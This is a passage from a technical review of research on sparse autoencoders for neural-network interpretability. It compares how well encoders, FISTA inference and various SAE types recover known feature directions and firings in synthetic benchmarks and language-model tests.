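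A badly chosen penalty could also make FISTA look worse than it is. The frozen-decoder condition used λ = 0.1, a thousand times the penalty used to train the SAEs (0.0001). Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for values of λ from 0.001 to 2. FISTA with the true directions did best with λ between 0.1 and 0.5, reaching an MCC of about 0.95. On most SAE decoders it did best with λ at about 0.5. For ReLU and JumpReLU with 5,000 features, replacing the encoder then raised the MCC from about 0.25 to about 0.4. They call this improvement modest, and most of the gap to 0.95 remains, but the increase is too large to describe as no effect.

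### The TopK exception

With 100 features, the TopK SAE learned fairly accurate directions, with an average cosine of 0.93. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report an MCC of about 0.87 for its decoder on held-out combinations. This figure appears to come from FISTA, since a decoder cannot produce codes by itself. Dictionary learning initialised with the TopK decoder also started at this MCC. With its own encoder, the SAE reached only 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations, which should be easier. Replacing the encoder therefore seems to have about doubled the MCC in the one case where the directions were good.

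The low precision of 0.49 fits this reading. TopK activated as many latents as there were features present, but about half of them were wrong, even though most of the learned directions were close to the true ones.

An average cosine of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of 22°, but the errors may have been concentrated in a few directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that 90% of the directions were close to the truth. If those 90% had a cosine of 0.99 and the other 10% had 0.39, the average would still be 0.93. A few features would then have very poor codes and the rest would have good ones, which could also produce an average MCC near 0.87. Dictionary learning that started from this decoder reached 0.94 within five rounds, while a random start took about 50.

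According to the paper's text, TopK's accurate directions disappear in larger models, but according to a figure caption, the cosine stays above 0.9 for every number of features. The precision of 0.03 at 5,000 features supports the text.

The paper's claims about the encoder also conflict. According to the main text, replacing the encoder brings no meaningful improvement. But one appendix reports consistent improvements, especially on held-out combinations, and another describes the encoder as the bottleneck. These claims are easier to reconcile if the benefit of replacing the encoder depends on how accurate the learned directions are.

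### Why a one-pass encoder cannot be exact

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE's encoder cannot recover every sparse code exactly when features outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active together. This holds even when a method that optimizes the code separately for each input could recover them all.

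The argument is short if the feature values are non-negative. Let wᵢⱼ be the amount that one unit of feature j adds to latent i before the ReLU. When feature i is active alone, latent i is correct only if wᵢᵢ = 1. When features i and j are both active, with values zᵢ and zⱼ, latent i equals zᵢ + wᵢⱼzⱼ, which is correct only if wᵢⱼ = 0. The ReLU cannot remove a positive extra term because it leaves positive values unchanged. Since any two features can occur together, every wᵢⱼ with i ≠ j must be zero, so the weights must form the identity matrix. As explained earlier, this is impossible when the activations have fewer dimensions than there are features.

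The restriction used in this proof also sets a minimum size for the error. If all the wᵢᵢ are 1, the root mean square of the other weights is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), the same expression as the Welch bound. This minimum is 0.11 for 100 features in 47 dimensions. With nine other features active and weights of mixed sign, the leakage on a latent is typically at least 0.18, compared with an average value of 0.5 for an active feature.

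Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related limit for noisy inputs whose features are either on or off. If a feature's direction is neither parallel nor orthogonal to some other feature's, no function of a single inner product with the input can give the exact probability that the feature is present. The limit holds even when there are no more features than dimensions, as with two coherent features in a plane, where the right encoder rows would recover the values exactly if there were no noise. The evidence for one feature depends on how well the other explains the same input, and a fixed inner product cannot take that into account for every input. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, because whether one TopK latent fires depends on the values of all the others.

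A more flexible encoder avoids these limits, but it can still depend on which combinations of features appeared in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. The training data included features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. An encoder with an extra hidden layer of 256 units recovered the combinations it was trained on almost perfectly, but when given inputs with features 1 and 3, it returned only combinations it had seen in training.

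### How both results can hold

The theorem by O'Neill and colleagues is a worst-case result about exact recovery of all sparse codes. They note that it is consistent with earlier proofs that an encoder recovers most codes from a suitable distribution if its weights start close to the true directions. The theorem does not establish whether the encoder or the learned directions cause more error in a trained SAE. If the directions are much worse, a provably inexact encoder can still contribute little to the total error.

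Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate this in experiments with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active. When they supplied the true dictionary, optimising the code for each input gave a higher MCC than any trained encoder. When the SAE had to learn the dictionary, the same optimisation did about as well as the SAE's encoder. They did not test a one-pass encoder trained with the true directions, so they could not measure how much error the encoder would add to a perfect dictionary.

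The two errors also affect each other during training, because an SAE uses its codes to update its directions. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, sparse coding, which optimises the codes for each input throughout training, scored about 10% higher than the SAE on both codes and directions. A poor encoder may therefore be one reason why an SAE learns poor directions, and replacing the encoder after training does not correct them.

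### The benefit of better inference at different angles

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) repeated the frozen-decoder test on a larger scale. Their inputs had 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 features, with about 60 features active at once. They trained SAEs on a million inputs for five epochs, so even in the largest model each feature occurred about 5,000 times in the data. The angle in the table corresponds to the average cosine, and the last column gives the share of the gap to a perfect MCC of 1 that FISTA closed.

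| SAE | Features | Average cosine | Angle | MCC, encoder | MCC, FISTA | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 11° | 0.833 | 0.975 | 85% |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 14° | 0.780 | 0.962 | 83% |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 39° | 0.555 | 0.672 | 26% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 68° | 0.157 | 0.168 | 1% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 11° | 0.862 | 0.947 | 62% |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 36° | 0.611 | 0.669 | 15% |
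| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 77° | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0% |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 80° | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0% |

Within each type of SAE, FISTA helped less as the directions became less accurate. When the average cosine was at least 0.97, most of the remaining error came from the encoder. Below 0.4, FISTA made almost no difference. The lowest cosines are close to chance, since 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.14. In the 768-dimensional model, FISTA increased the variance that TopK reconstructed from 40% to 42% but did not improve the MCC.

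The number of features increases along with the angle in this table, and more features also make inference harder. But inference cannot be the whole difficulty, because when Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries with FISTA in place of an encoder, these recovered the true directions and codes almost perfectly at every size. Better inference may not fully explain this result, since their method, ConSDL, also recalculates the values without the penalty and discourages similar directions from being active together.

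This table and the TopK exception at 100 features support a conditional version of the claim by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Correcting the encoder cannot recover features missing from the dictionary, but once the learned directions are good, the encoder can become the larger source of error.

### The missing rotation experiment

These studies compare dictionaries that differ in many ways besides angle. In the study by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the average cosines with 100 features ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 between types of SAE. But each type also has its own sparsity mechanism, and training may tilt its directions towards different features. Using FISTA for all the decoders removes the differences between encoders but not those between dictionaries. The comparison can therefore show that one dictionary produces better codes than another, but not how much of the improvement comes from a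 smaller angle.

A controlled test would start with the true directions and rotate each by an angle such as 5°, 10° or 20°. One version would rotate them in random directions and another towards features that are often active at the same time. For each set of rotated directions, the experimenter would compute codes with FISTA and with a new encoder trained while the decoder is frozen, then measure MCC, precision and recall for both. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

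Without it, we don't know how much a cosine of 0.9 reduces accuracy. The proofs about inexact dictionaries cover only much smaller errors. Two dictionaries with the same average cosine could also produce codes of very different quality, because aimed tilts do more damage than random ones.

### Probing tests on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested classical dictionary learning on real activations, where the true directions are unknown. They trained classifiers on the codes for eight text-classification tasks and measured accuracy on new text.

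| Accuracy, average of eight tasks | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, DL-FISTA did better than a TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. It did better than the raw activations on six. Its advantage on Pythia-70M, with 2,048 latents, is about as small as the variation between training runs. (A caption in the paper wrongly labels the Pythia results as Gemma's.)

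These results show that per-input inference is practical with thousands of latents. They do not explain why the SAE scored lower on Gemma, because DL-FISTA changed both the directions and the inference method. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not run FISTA on a frozen SAE decoder for either language model. The tasks also do not deliberately hold out combinations of features, so they do not test the weakness found with the synthetic data.

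O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on GPT-2 small by asking one language model to explain what a latent responds to and another to predict from that explanation when the latent fires. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer. It was about 0.6 for both a standard SAE and a method that optimised each code separately, although the researchers had not tuned that method for this scale. This is some evidence against the worry that a stronger encoder would find features that are harder to interpret, but a high F1 score is not evidence that the learned directions are accurate.

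## Direction accuracy and firing accuracy in large synthetic tests

The frozen-decoder tests scored codes mainly by correlation, which can stay high even when half of a latent's firings are false. Some larger synthetic tests directly check whether each latent fires on the right inputs, and score the learned directions separately. The two scores usually rise and fall together, but either can improve while the other gets worse.

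### The benchmark and its scores

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The chance that a feature is present ranges from 40% for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever is always a dog, and at most one child of each parent can be present. The benchmark also adds weak random correlations between features' occurrences. An average input contains 34 features, typically with strengths of 4 to 5. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

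The benchmark pairs latents with true directions one to one, choosing the pairs that maximize the sum of their absolute cosines. The direction score is the average cosine of these pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this score MCC, although it does not use the codes.

For the firing score, the benchmark assigns each latent to the feature with the nearest true direction and counts any value above zero as firing. It then computes

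F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the latent's precision and R its recall, and averages over the latents. A latent with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.62. The assignment need not be one to one, so two latents can both count as good detectors of the same feature.

### Precision and recall at different values of L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Part of this trade-off is arithmetic. Unless several latents track the same feature, an SAE with an L0 of 45 must have at least 11 false firings on an input with 34 features, so its precision cannot exceed 0.76. An SAE with 4,096 latents also has no latent for most of the 16,384 features, so fewer than 34 correct firings are possible.

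The later experiments used an L0 of 25, which seemed to suit most of the SAEs. Using one value for both scores is weak evidence that the two peak at similar L0 values.

Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 across all L0 values, about 0.88. They are trained to reconstruct the input from the first 128 latents alone, and also from the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set. This encourages the early latents to represent common, general features. Matryoshka SAEs also had the best direction score, although they reconstructed the input poorly.

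Supervised classifiers did better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic-regression probe on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the average F1 was 0.974. The comparison favours the probes, since each had a threshold tuned to maximise its F1. But a probe, like one row of an SAE's encoder, is a linear function followed by a threshold, so a one-pass encoder with the right weights could detect these features almost perfectly.

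This is compatible with the proof that such an encoder cannot return exact values. With random directions, 34 features of strength 4.5 typically cause cross-talk of about 0.9 on any other latent, which a threshold can usually remove without losing features of strength 4 or 5. The SAEs must therefore have stopped at 0.88 because of the weights that training found, not the form of the encoder. One likely reason is that SAEs with too few latents mix features.

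### Good reconstruction from the wrong latents

The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed best of the five but had poor direction and firing scores, even though its method should have an advantage over a one-pass encoder. It has no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder until it has made k choices, so each choice takes the earlier ones into account.

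To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. The true directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions fell, the other SAEs reconstructed less well, as expected, but matching pursuit reconstructed better, even though its direction score and F1 both fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits chance overlaps between directions.

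A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the remainder is unrelated to any latent, the best of 4,096 random directions will still account for about 1.7% of its squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. Ten such choices would remove about 16% and 40%, respectively. A one-pass encoder is less likely to fit these chance matches because it computes every latent from the original input.

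More elaborate inference does not always have this effect. The dictionaries that Choi and colleagues trained with FISTA recovered the true directions almost perfectly. The difference may arise because the Lasso leaves a latent at zero unless its inner product with the remainder exceeds λ, whereas this version of matching pursuit has no such threshold and makes all k selections even if nothing recognisable is left.

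### Better directions with less accurate firings

In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of a feature's strength across inputs from 0.5 to 10 and left the average strength at 4 to 5. The direction score improved, but F1 fell for every kind of SAE.

They attribute the difference to the mix of strong and weak occurrences. Strong occurrences make a feature's direction stand out, so it is easier to learn. But the wider range also includes many weak occurrences, which are hard to distinguish from cross-talk. The proof by Arora and colleagues rules out weak occurrences by requiring every feature to be either absent or clearly present.

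The way the benchmark counts features may exaggerate the fall in F1. The benchmark draws a random strength for each present feature and sets negative values to zero. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the strengths become zero. Under the paper's definition, these features still count as present. If the code follows that definition, no SAE could detect those occurrences.

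Stronger correlations between features had a smaller effect. They generally improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, which fits the earlier finding that SAEs mix correlated features. But the direction scores showed no clear trend.

### Nearly all the directions, or almost none

SynthSAEBench deliberately gives its SAEs fewer latents than there are features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 of each. The features have random directions in 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 are present per input, equal to the SAEs' L0. With so few dimensions, the typical cosine between two true directions is about 0.1, nearly three times as large as in SynthSAEBench.

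A feature counts as recovered if some learned direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its true direction. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonably good.

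Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can fire on each input, which leaves training less freedom to find other solutions. Unlike BatchTopK, TopK cannot adapt to the number of features present, which varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, however, TopK's directions deteriorated at smaller numbers of features than those of a ReLU SAE.

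In a second dataset, the most common features were present on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages give every feature equal weight, which makes the result look worse than it would on a typical input. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If TopK recovered exactly the most common features, it would have directions for nearly all occurrences. Under the same assumption, the other SAEs would still lack directions for around half of them.

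Korznikov and colleagues measured the accuracy of the directions in these tests but not the accuracy of the firings, and the two could differ greatly. Suppose an encoder has all 3,200 true directions and keeps the 20 latents with the largest inner products. If 20 features are present at a strength of 1, the cross-talk on each latent is typically about 0.45. So many features are absent that some of their inner products will exceed 1 by chance, so only about a third of the 20 selected latents would be correct.

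Per-input inference should do better, but even that may be unreliable on this dataset because it has too few dimensions. Reliable inference would require about 200 dimensions instead of 100, according to the formula that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used to choose the size of their data. Training can still find accurate directions because it averages over many inputs, so errors in individual codes partly cancel. A direction score of nearly 100% therefore doesn't guarantee accurate firing.

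### Random directions in a language model

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether the usual tests on language models would reveal bad directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B but prevented parts of each SAE from learning freely:

- In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values.
- In another, the encoder weights did.
- In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

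The paper summarises the comparison with the following scores.

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The interpretability test scores explanations written by a language model, much like the test that O'Neill and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small. The editing test checks whether changing some latents alters one fact without altering related ones.

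If Gemma has true directions, the soft-frozen restriction implies a minimum angular error. Among 73,728 uniformly random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one nearest to a given true direction is typically about 85° away. The restriction keeps each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so this one can move at most 37° and must stay at least about 48° from the true direction. The minimum could be smaller for starting directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations, which the researchers also used.

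An SAE can therefore score close to a fully trained one even when its directions have very large angular errors. This is plausible because the soft-frozen SAE can still learn its encoder weights freely, and these determine when each latent fires. The fully trained SAE's directions could still be more accurate, but these tests would barely show the difference.

### The number of active features

The number of features, their coherence and the number active at once all affect how difficult a crowded dataset is. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, varied the number active at once. They trained a small network with fewer dimensions than features to predict labels that depend on a few active features. The network's activations are a linear mixture of the features, so each feature has a true direction. They then tried to recover the feature values from these activations.

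A supervised Lasso was nearly perfect at all three sparsity levels tested. Unsupervised dictionary learning, which had to find the directions as well as the codes, reached an MCC (computed from the codes) of about 0.86 when only one feature was active at a time. Its score fell notably as more features became active.

The supervised method succeeded at every level, so the activations must have contained enough information, and the difficulty came from learning the dictionary. Even the best score is lower than it could be. With one active feature, every activation lies along a single true direction, so grouping activations that point the same way is in principle enough to learn the dictionary.

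Zhou and Klindt present their theory as an explanation of why SAEs succeed. Their theorem guarantees that, once the mixture is known, the correct sparse code is unique and standard sparse-coding methods can find it. It does not guarantee that an SAE will learn the mixture, which is the step that failed as more features became active.

### The coherence of the true directions

Coherence is harder to isolate because it also affects the direction score. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, generated 16 features in eight dimensions, with one, two or four active at a time. In half of the settings, the true directions were random. In the others, each direction combined a random direction, weighted by √0.3, with a direction shared by all 16, weighted by √0.7, so the typical cosine between two features was about 0.7.

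An SAE could score well on these coherent features without learning to distinguish them. If all 16 latents pointed along the shared direction, their average cosine with the true directions would be about 0.84. Xiao and Wilson recognise the problem and compare training methods only within each setting, not between coherent and random features.

Their main experiments, which study the effect of a network's readout, come closer to isolating coherence. The readout is the final linear layer that turns an activation into output scores. It can stretch some directions much more than others, and they varied the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch up to 100. The stretch is reversible, so it loses no information, and it does not change which features are active or how strongly. But it pulls the features' directions towards the most stretched axis, and at a ratio of 100 the typical cosine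 between two features rises from about 0.35 to about 0.7.

The next table shows results for two active features and a ratio of 100. The two values in the last column come from stretching the activations by the readout and by its inverse.

| | Original coordinates | Stretched coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Direction score | 0.84 | 0.50, 0.48 |
| F1 for firing | 0.79 | 0.38, 0.34 |

Sixteen random directions in eight dimensions would have a direction score of about 0.5, so SAEs trained on the stretched activations did no better than chance. Xiao and Wilson calculated the direction score after mapping the learned directions back to the original coordinates, which can magnify small errors by up to 100 times. This mapping does not affect F1, which depends only on which latents fire, but F1 also fell by more than half. The two rows come from separate training runs, so they do not show how directions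 and firings are related within a single SAE.

Besides raising coherence, the stretch gives errors along some directions up to 10,000 times as much weight in the loss as errors along others. In a further test, correcting only these weights raised the direction score from 0.48 to 0.63, while reversing the stretch completely raised it to 0.82. Coherence can therefore explain at most part of the damage.

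Xiao and Wilson also applied this stretch in the experiment that varied the overlap between features and how many features were active. Training in the original coordinates gave the better average direction score in 10 of 12 settings. The disadvantage of stretched coordinates depends on the number of active features and the learning rate as well as on the overlap.

### Penalising overlap between learned directions

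If coherence makes leakage worse, a penalty on overlap like the one Till suggested in his forum post might help. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a version equal to λ times the sum of the squared cosines between pairs of learned directions. It measures coherence by μ, the average squared cosine over all pairs, rather than by the largest cosine.

Their argument assumes that the dictionary is correct and that inner products give the code. If z is the true code, the inner-product code is DᵀDz, so the leakage is (DᵀD − I)z. For K active features chosen at random out of d, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared length of the leakage is

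Kσ²(d − 1)μ.

Halving μ therefore halves the squared leakage. Miller and colleagues use this quantity to bound how far the model's output can differ from the ideal result when someone changes one feature.

The penalty can lower μ to about the level of random directions, but barely below it. In m dimensions, μ cannot be lower than the square of the Welch bound, and it averages 1/m for random directions. With the 65,536 latents and 2,304 dimensions of the main experiment, the minimum is 96% of the random average.

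For that experiment, they trained SAEs with and without the penalty on mathematical problems, inserted each one into Gemma 2 2B, and then fine-tuned the model around it. In 30 word problems, they switched off the latent for a person's first name and turned on the latent for another name. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

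Results on other measures were less consistent. The strongest penalty also preserved more of the original wording, with an overlap of 0.773 compared with 0.763 without a penalty, but the two weaker penalties reduced the overlap to 0.746 and 0.730.

Some true directions may be close together, in which case a penalty that forces their latents apart would create angular error. To see when this matters, suppose two features have true directions at an angle φ, and the penalty makes the learned directions orthogonal by tilting each outwards by the same amount. The table gives the leakage on one latent per unit of the other feature.

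| Angle φ between the features | Tilt of each latent | Inner products, true directions | Exact solve, true directions | Either rule, orthogonal directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 5° | 0.17 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 60° | 15° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 30° | 30° | 0.87 | 0 | 0.50 |

The penalty makes both directions wrong, but it roughly halves the leakage when activations are read with inner products. When they are read with an exact solve, the penalty creates leakage where there was none. The argument is therefore correct for inner products, and the objection is correct for an exact solve. According to measurements by Costa and Tolooshams, a trained SAE with a free encoder is closer to the exact solve for latents that are often active together, so the objection is more relevant to those latents.

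As with the outward tilts described earlier, the reconstruction error doesn't necessarily prevent this tilt if both latents are allowed to fire. But the tilt uses an extra latent on inputs that contain only one of the features, so a strict limit on L0 would discourage it.

The penalty would reduce angular error if training, rather than the network, caused the overlap. When positive correlation has tilted the learned directions of two orthogonal features towards each other, pushing them apart moves each closer to its true direction. We can't tell from the learned directions alone which case applies. A single penalty on all pairs would correct some of these tilts, but it would also push apart the learned directions of features whose true directions do overlap.

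The name-swapping experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Gemma's true directions are unknown, and Miller and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model, which could have adapted to whatever directions the SAE supplied. More reliable edits are therefore not evidence that the penalised directions matched those of the original model. The same doubt applies to the more reproducible supports that Nelson and colleagues obtained with their penalty. A more direct test would train SAEs with and without the penalty on synthetic features with known, coherent directions, and compare their F1 scores.

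Transforming the inputs can reduce coherence without forcing the learned directions away from the true ones. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. This changes the true directions, but an SAE trained on the whitened activations can still learn the changed directions correctly. In the synthetic tests by Xiao and Wilson, whitening gave a higher F1 than only removing the readout's stretch in 34 of 36 comparisons. But whitening acts on the whole space at once, so it cannot make every coherent pair orthogonal when there are more features than dimensions.

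## Correct directions whose latents do not fire

An SAE can learn a feature's direction almost exactly and still have a latent that never fires for it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked each feature for this problem in a small network with known feature directions, and found five cases in the main run. In all five, the learned direction pointed the opposite way from the feature. The usual matching score hides this because it ignores the sign of the cosine.

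### A small network with known directions

Bal trained a network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, with a strength between 0 and 1. Later features counted less in the loss, and the network dropped the ten least important ones. The network's weights give the true direction of each of the other 22. An input contains 1.1 of these features on average.

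The SAEs have 128 latents. A feature counts as recovered if the absolute cosine between its true direction and some learned direction is at least 0.90. The table gives averages over three training runs of TopK SAEs.

| Active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Reconstruction improves as the directions get worse, as expected when L0 is too high. In eight dimensions, non-negative combinations of nine suitably placed directions can reproduce any activation, so an L0 limit of 13 hardly constrains the SAE. The 11% in the last row is no better than chance, since 128 random directions in eight dimensions also have an 11% probability of including at least one that passes the 0.90 threshold for a given feature.

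### Which recovered features have a silent latent

Bal matched each feature to the latent with the largest absolute cosine and ran three tests on the pair:

- Firing: present 500 inputs that contain only this feature, and count how often the latent is above zero.
- Ablation: on such inputs, set the latent to zero, decode, and pass the result through the network's output layer. Divide the drop in this feature's output by the average change in the other outputs.
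- Steering: on inputs without the feature, force the latent to a fixed value and measure how much the feature's output rises, again relative to the others.

The main results come from a rerun with fixed seeds and a single processor thread, so repeating it on the same system gives identical numbers. The rerun compares a good SAE, which has four active latents, with a deliberately degraded one, which has 13.

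| | 4 active | 13 active |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, of 22 features | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the latent never fires | 2 | 3 |
| Absolute cosines of those pairs | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |
| Median ablation ratio | 134 | 68 |
| 95% interval for the median | 107 to 167 | 22 to 106 |

(The medians also include a few pairs for features that the network had mostly dropped.)

When the latent fired, a higher cosine similarity generally went with a larger ablation ratio. The correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of the ratio was 0.859 across 21 pairs in the good SAE and 0.471 across 18 pairs in the degraded one. Bal concludes that cosine similarity is least reliable in the dictionaries that most need checking. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With so few pairs, the usual 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.68 to 0.94 and 0.01 to 0.77), and each SAE comes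 from a single training run.

A latent can also fire for the right feature and give the wrong value. In the earlier runs, Bal took an SAE with four active latents per input, kept the same latents active and the decoder fixed, and recalculated the values to fit each input better. The squared error fell by 65% but the average value hardly changed, so individual values had been too high or too low by amounts that cancelled out. In an L1 SAE with similar sparsity, the same procedure raised the values by 22.5% on average, because the L1 penalty had shrunk them. A better fit does not prove that the new values are closer to the true ones, since most of the four active latents on a typical input do not correspond to a feature that is present.

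### Where the figure of 77% comes from

The paper's abstract gives a much higher failure rate, stating that up to 77% of features that pass the 0.90 bar in a degraded SAE have a latent that never fires. The figure is also in the title of Bal's earlier forum post, *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (mohamed_bal, 2026).

It comes from the first run, in which 17 of 22 latents in the degraded SAE never fired for their matched feature. But those 22 pairs include every feature with its nearest latent, however far apart the two directions were. At a recovery rate of 11%, only two or three of the pairs can have met the recovery threshold. Bal names only one pair among the 17 that met it, with a cosine of 0.92.

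The other pairs are roughly what chance would produce. Among 128 random directions, the one nearest a given feature typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.83 with it, and half the time it points away from the feature. If the encoder weights are similar to the decoder directions, a latent that points away does not fire when the feature appears alone. That would account for about 11 of the 17.

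The rerun used the same settings, but 18 of 22 features passed the threshold instead of two or three. Bal attributes the difference to the new procedure converging to different weights. The change in counts is far larger than the variation between the three original runs, so the two degraded SAEs are hardly comparable, and 3 of 18 is the better estimate of how often a recovered feature has a latent that does not fire.

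### One latent for two opposite features

Both silent cases in the good SAE occur because the matching ignores signs and assigns one latent to two opposite features. Features 1 and 8 have a cosine of −0.9998 in the network's weights, so they point in nearly opposite directions, like the pair in the smallest case of superposition. Latent 78 points along feature 1 and fires on every input that contains feature 1 alone, where its ablation ratio is 535. It is also the best match for feature 8, with an absolute cosine of 0.9997. Features 0 and 5 share latent 22 in the same way, and three opposite pairs explain the three silent cases in the degraded SAE.

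Let v be the direction of feature 1, so that feature 8 points along −v. If feature 1 has strength a and feature 8 has strength b, the activation is (a − b)v. A latent that takes the inner product with v and applies a ReLU returns a − b if that is positive and zero otherwise.

| Feature 1 | Feature 8 | Latent along v | Latent along −v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
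| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first latent cannot measure both features, whatever its encoder weights, because inputs along v and −v always have opposite inner products with those weights.

Bal calls this failure structural and argues that no improvement in the SAE can remove it. But the last column shows that a second latent, pointing along −v, would detect feature 8 whenever it appears alone. For this reason, the proof about split features in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a separate latent for each sign. An SAE with 128 latents for 22 features has more than enough latents to do the same.

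The good SAE probably represents features 5 and 8 with other latents. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, with an average squared strength of a third when present. If their directions in the network have a length of about one, leaving both out would add about 0.033 to the average squared error, which is three times the total error of the earlier SAEs with four active latents. So unless the rerun reconstructed much worse, latents that the audit did not examine must have supplied most of these two features. Even if one of them had a cosine of +0.999 with feature 8, the matching would still have chosen latent 78, at −0.9997, and recorded a failure.

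With the sign included, the angle between latent 78 and feature 8 is about 179°, which is nearly the largest possible error under the definition of angular error used here. Forcing latent 78 to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 with a ratio of 310, one of the highest in the audit. Subtracting v is the same as adding −v, so this result confirms that the two directions are nearly opposite. But it provides no evidence about what the SAE detects, because the SAE cannot itself produce negative latent values.

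A one-to-one assignment would not have credited one latent with two features. Xiao and Wilson use one-to-one assignment to score firing, choosing the pairs on one set of examples and keeping them fixed for another. Bal deliberately avoided this so that shared latents would show up in the results. They are easy to find because one latent appears twice in the list of matches, with opposite signs.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes changing the latent so that its output is zero between a learned negative threshold and a learned positive one, and takes a signed value outside them. A single direction can then represent both features, but anyone reading the code has to interpret the two signs separately. When both features are present, the latent still gives only their difference.

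### Losing the top-k competition

A latent can also fail to fire because other latents have the k largest scores. Suppose latent 1 has exactly the right direction, f₁, and its encoder weights are 0.9f₁. Latent 2's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with f₁, and its encoder weights are 1.2 times that direction. When feature 1 is present alone at a strength of 1, latent 1 scores 0.90 and latent 2 scores 0.96, so with k = 1 only latent 2 fires. This can happen because the encoder weights can have any length, even though the decoder's directions all have length one.

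Bal attributes most of the original 17 failures to this competition. The rerun has only one possible case, which appeared on Windows but not on Linux. The degraded SAE had 18 recovered features and three silent latents on Linux, but 19 recovered features and four silent latents on Windows. The extra feature has no opposite partner, and its cosine is 0.924, an angle of 22°. Its latent's score was so close to the selection limit that tiny rounding differences decided whether it fired.

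A well-aligned latent should rarely miss the top 13, because among 128 random directions in eight dimensions, only about 11 have a cosine above 0.5 with a given feature. A latent with a cosine of 0.924 would miss the top 13 only if its encoder differed considerably from its decoder direction. None of the failures in the rerun involved a silent latent whose direction was nearly perfect and had the right sign.

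### How encoder weights change cross-talk

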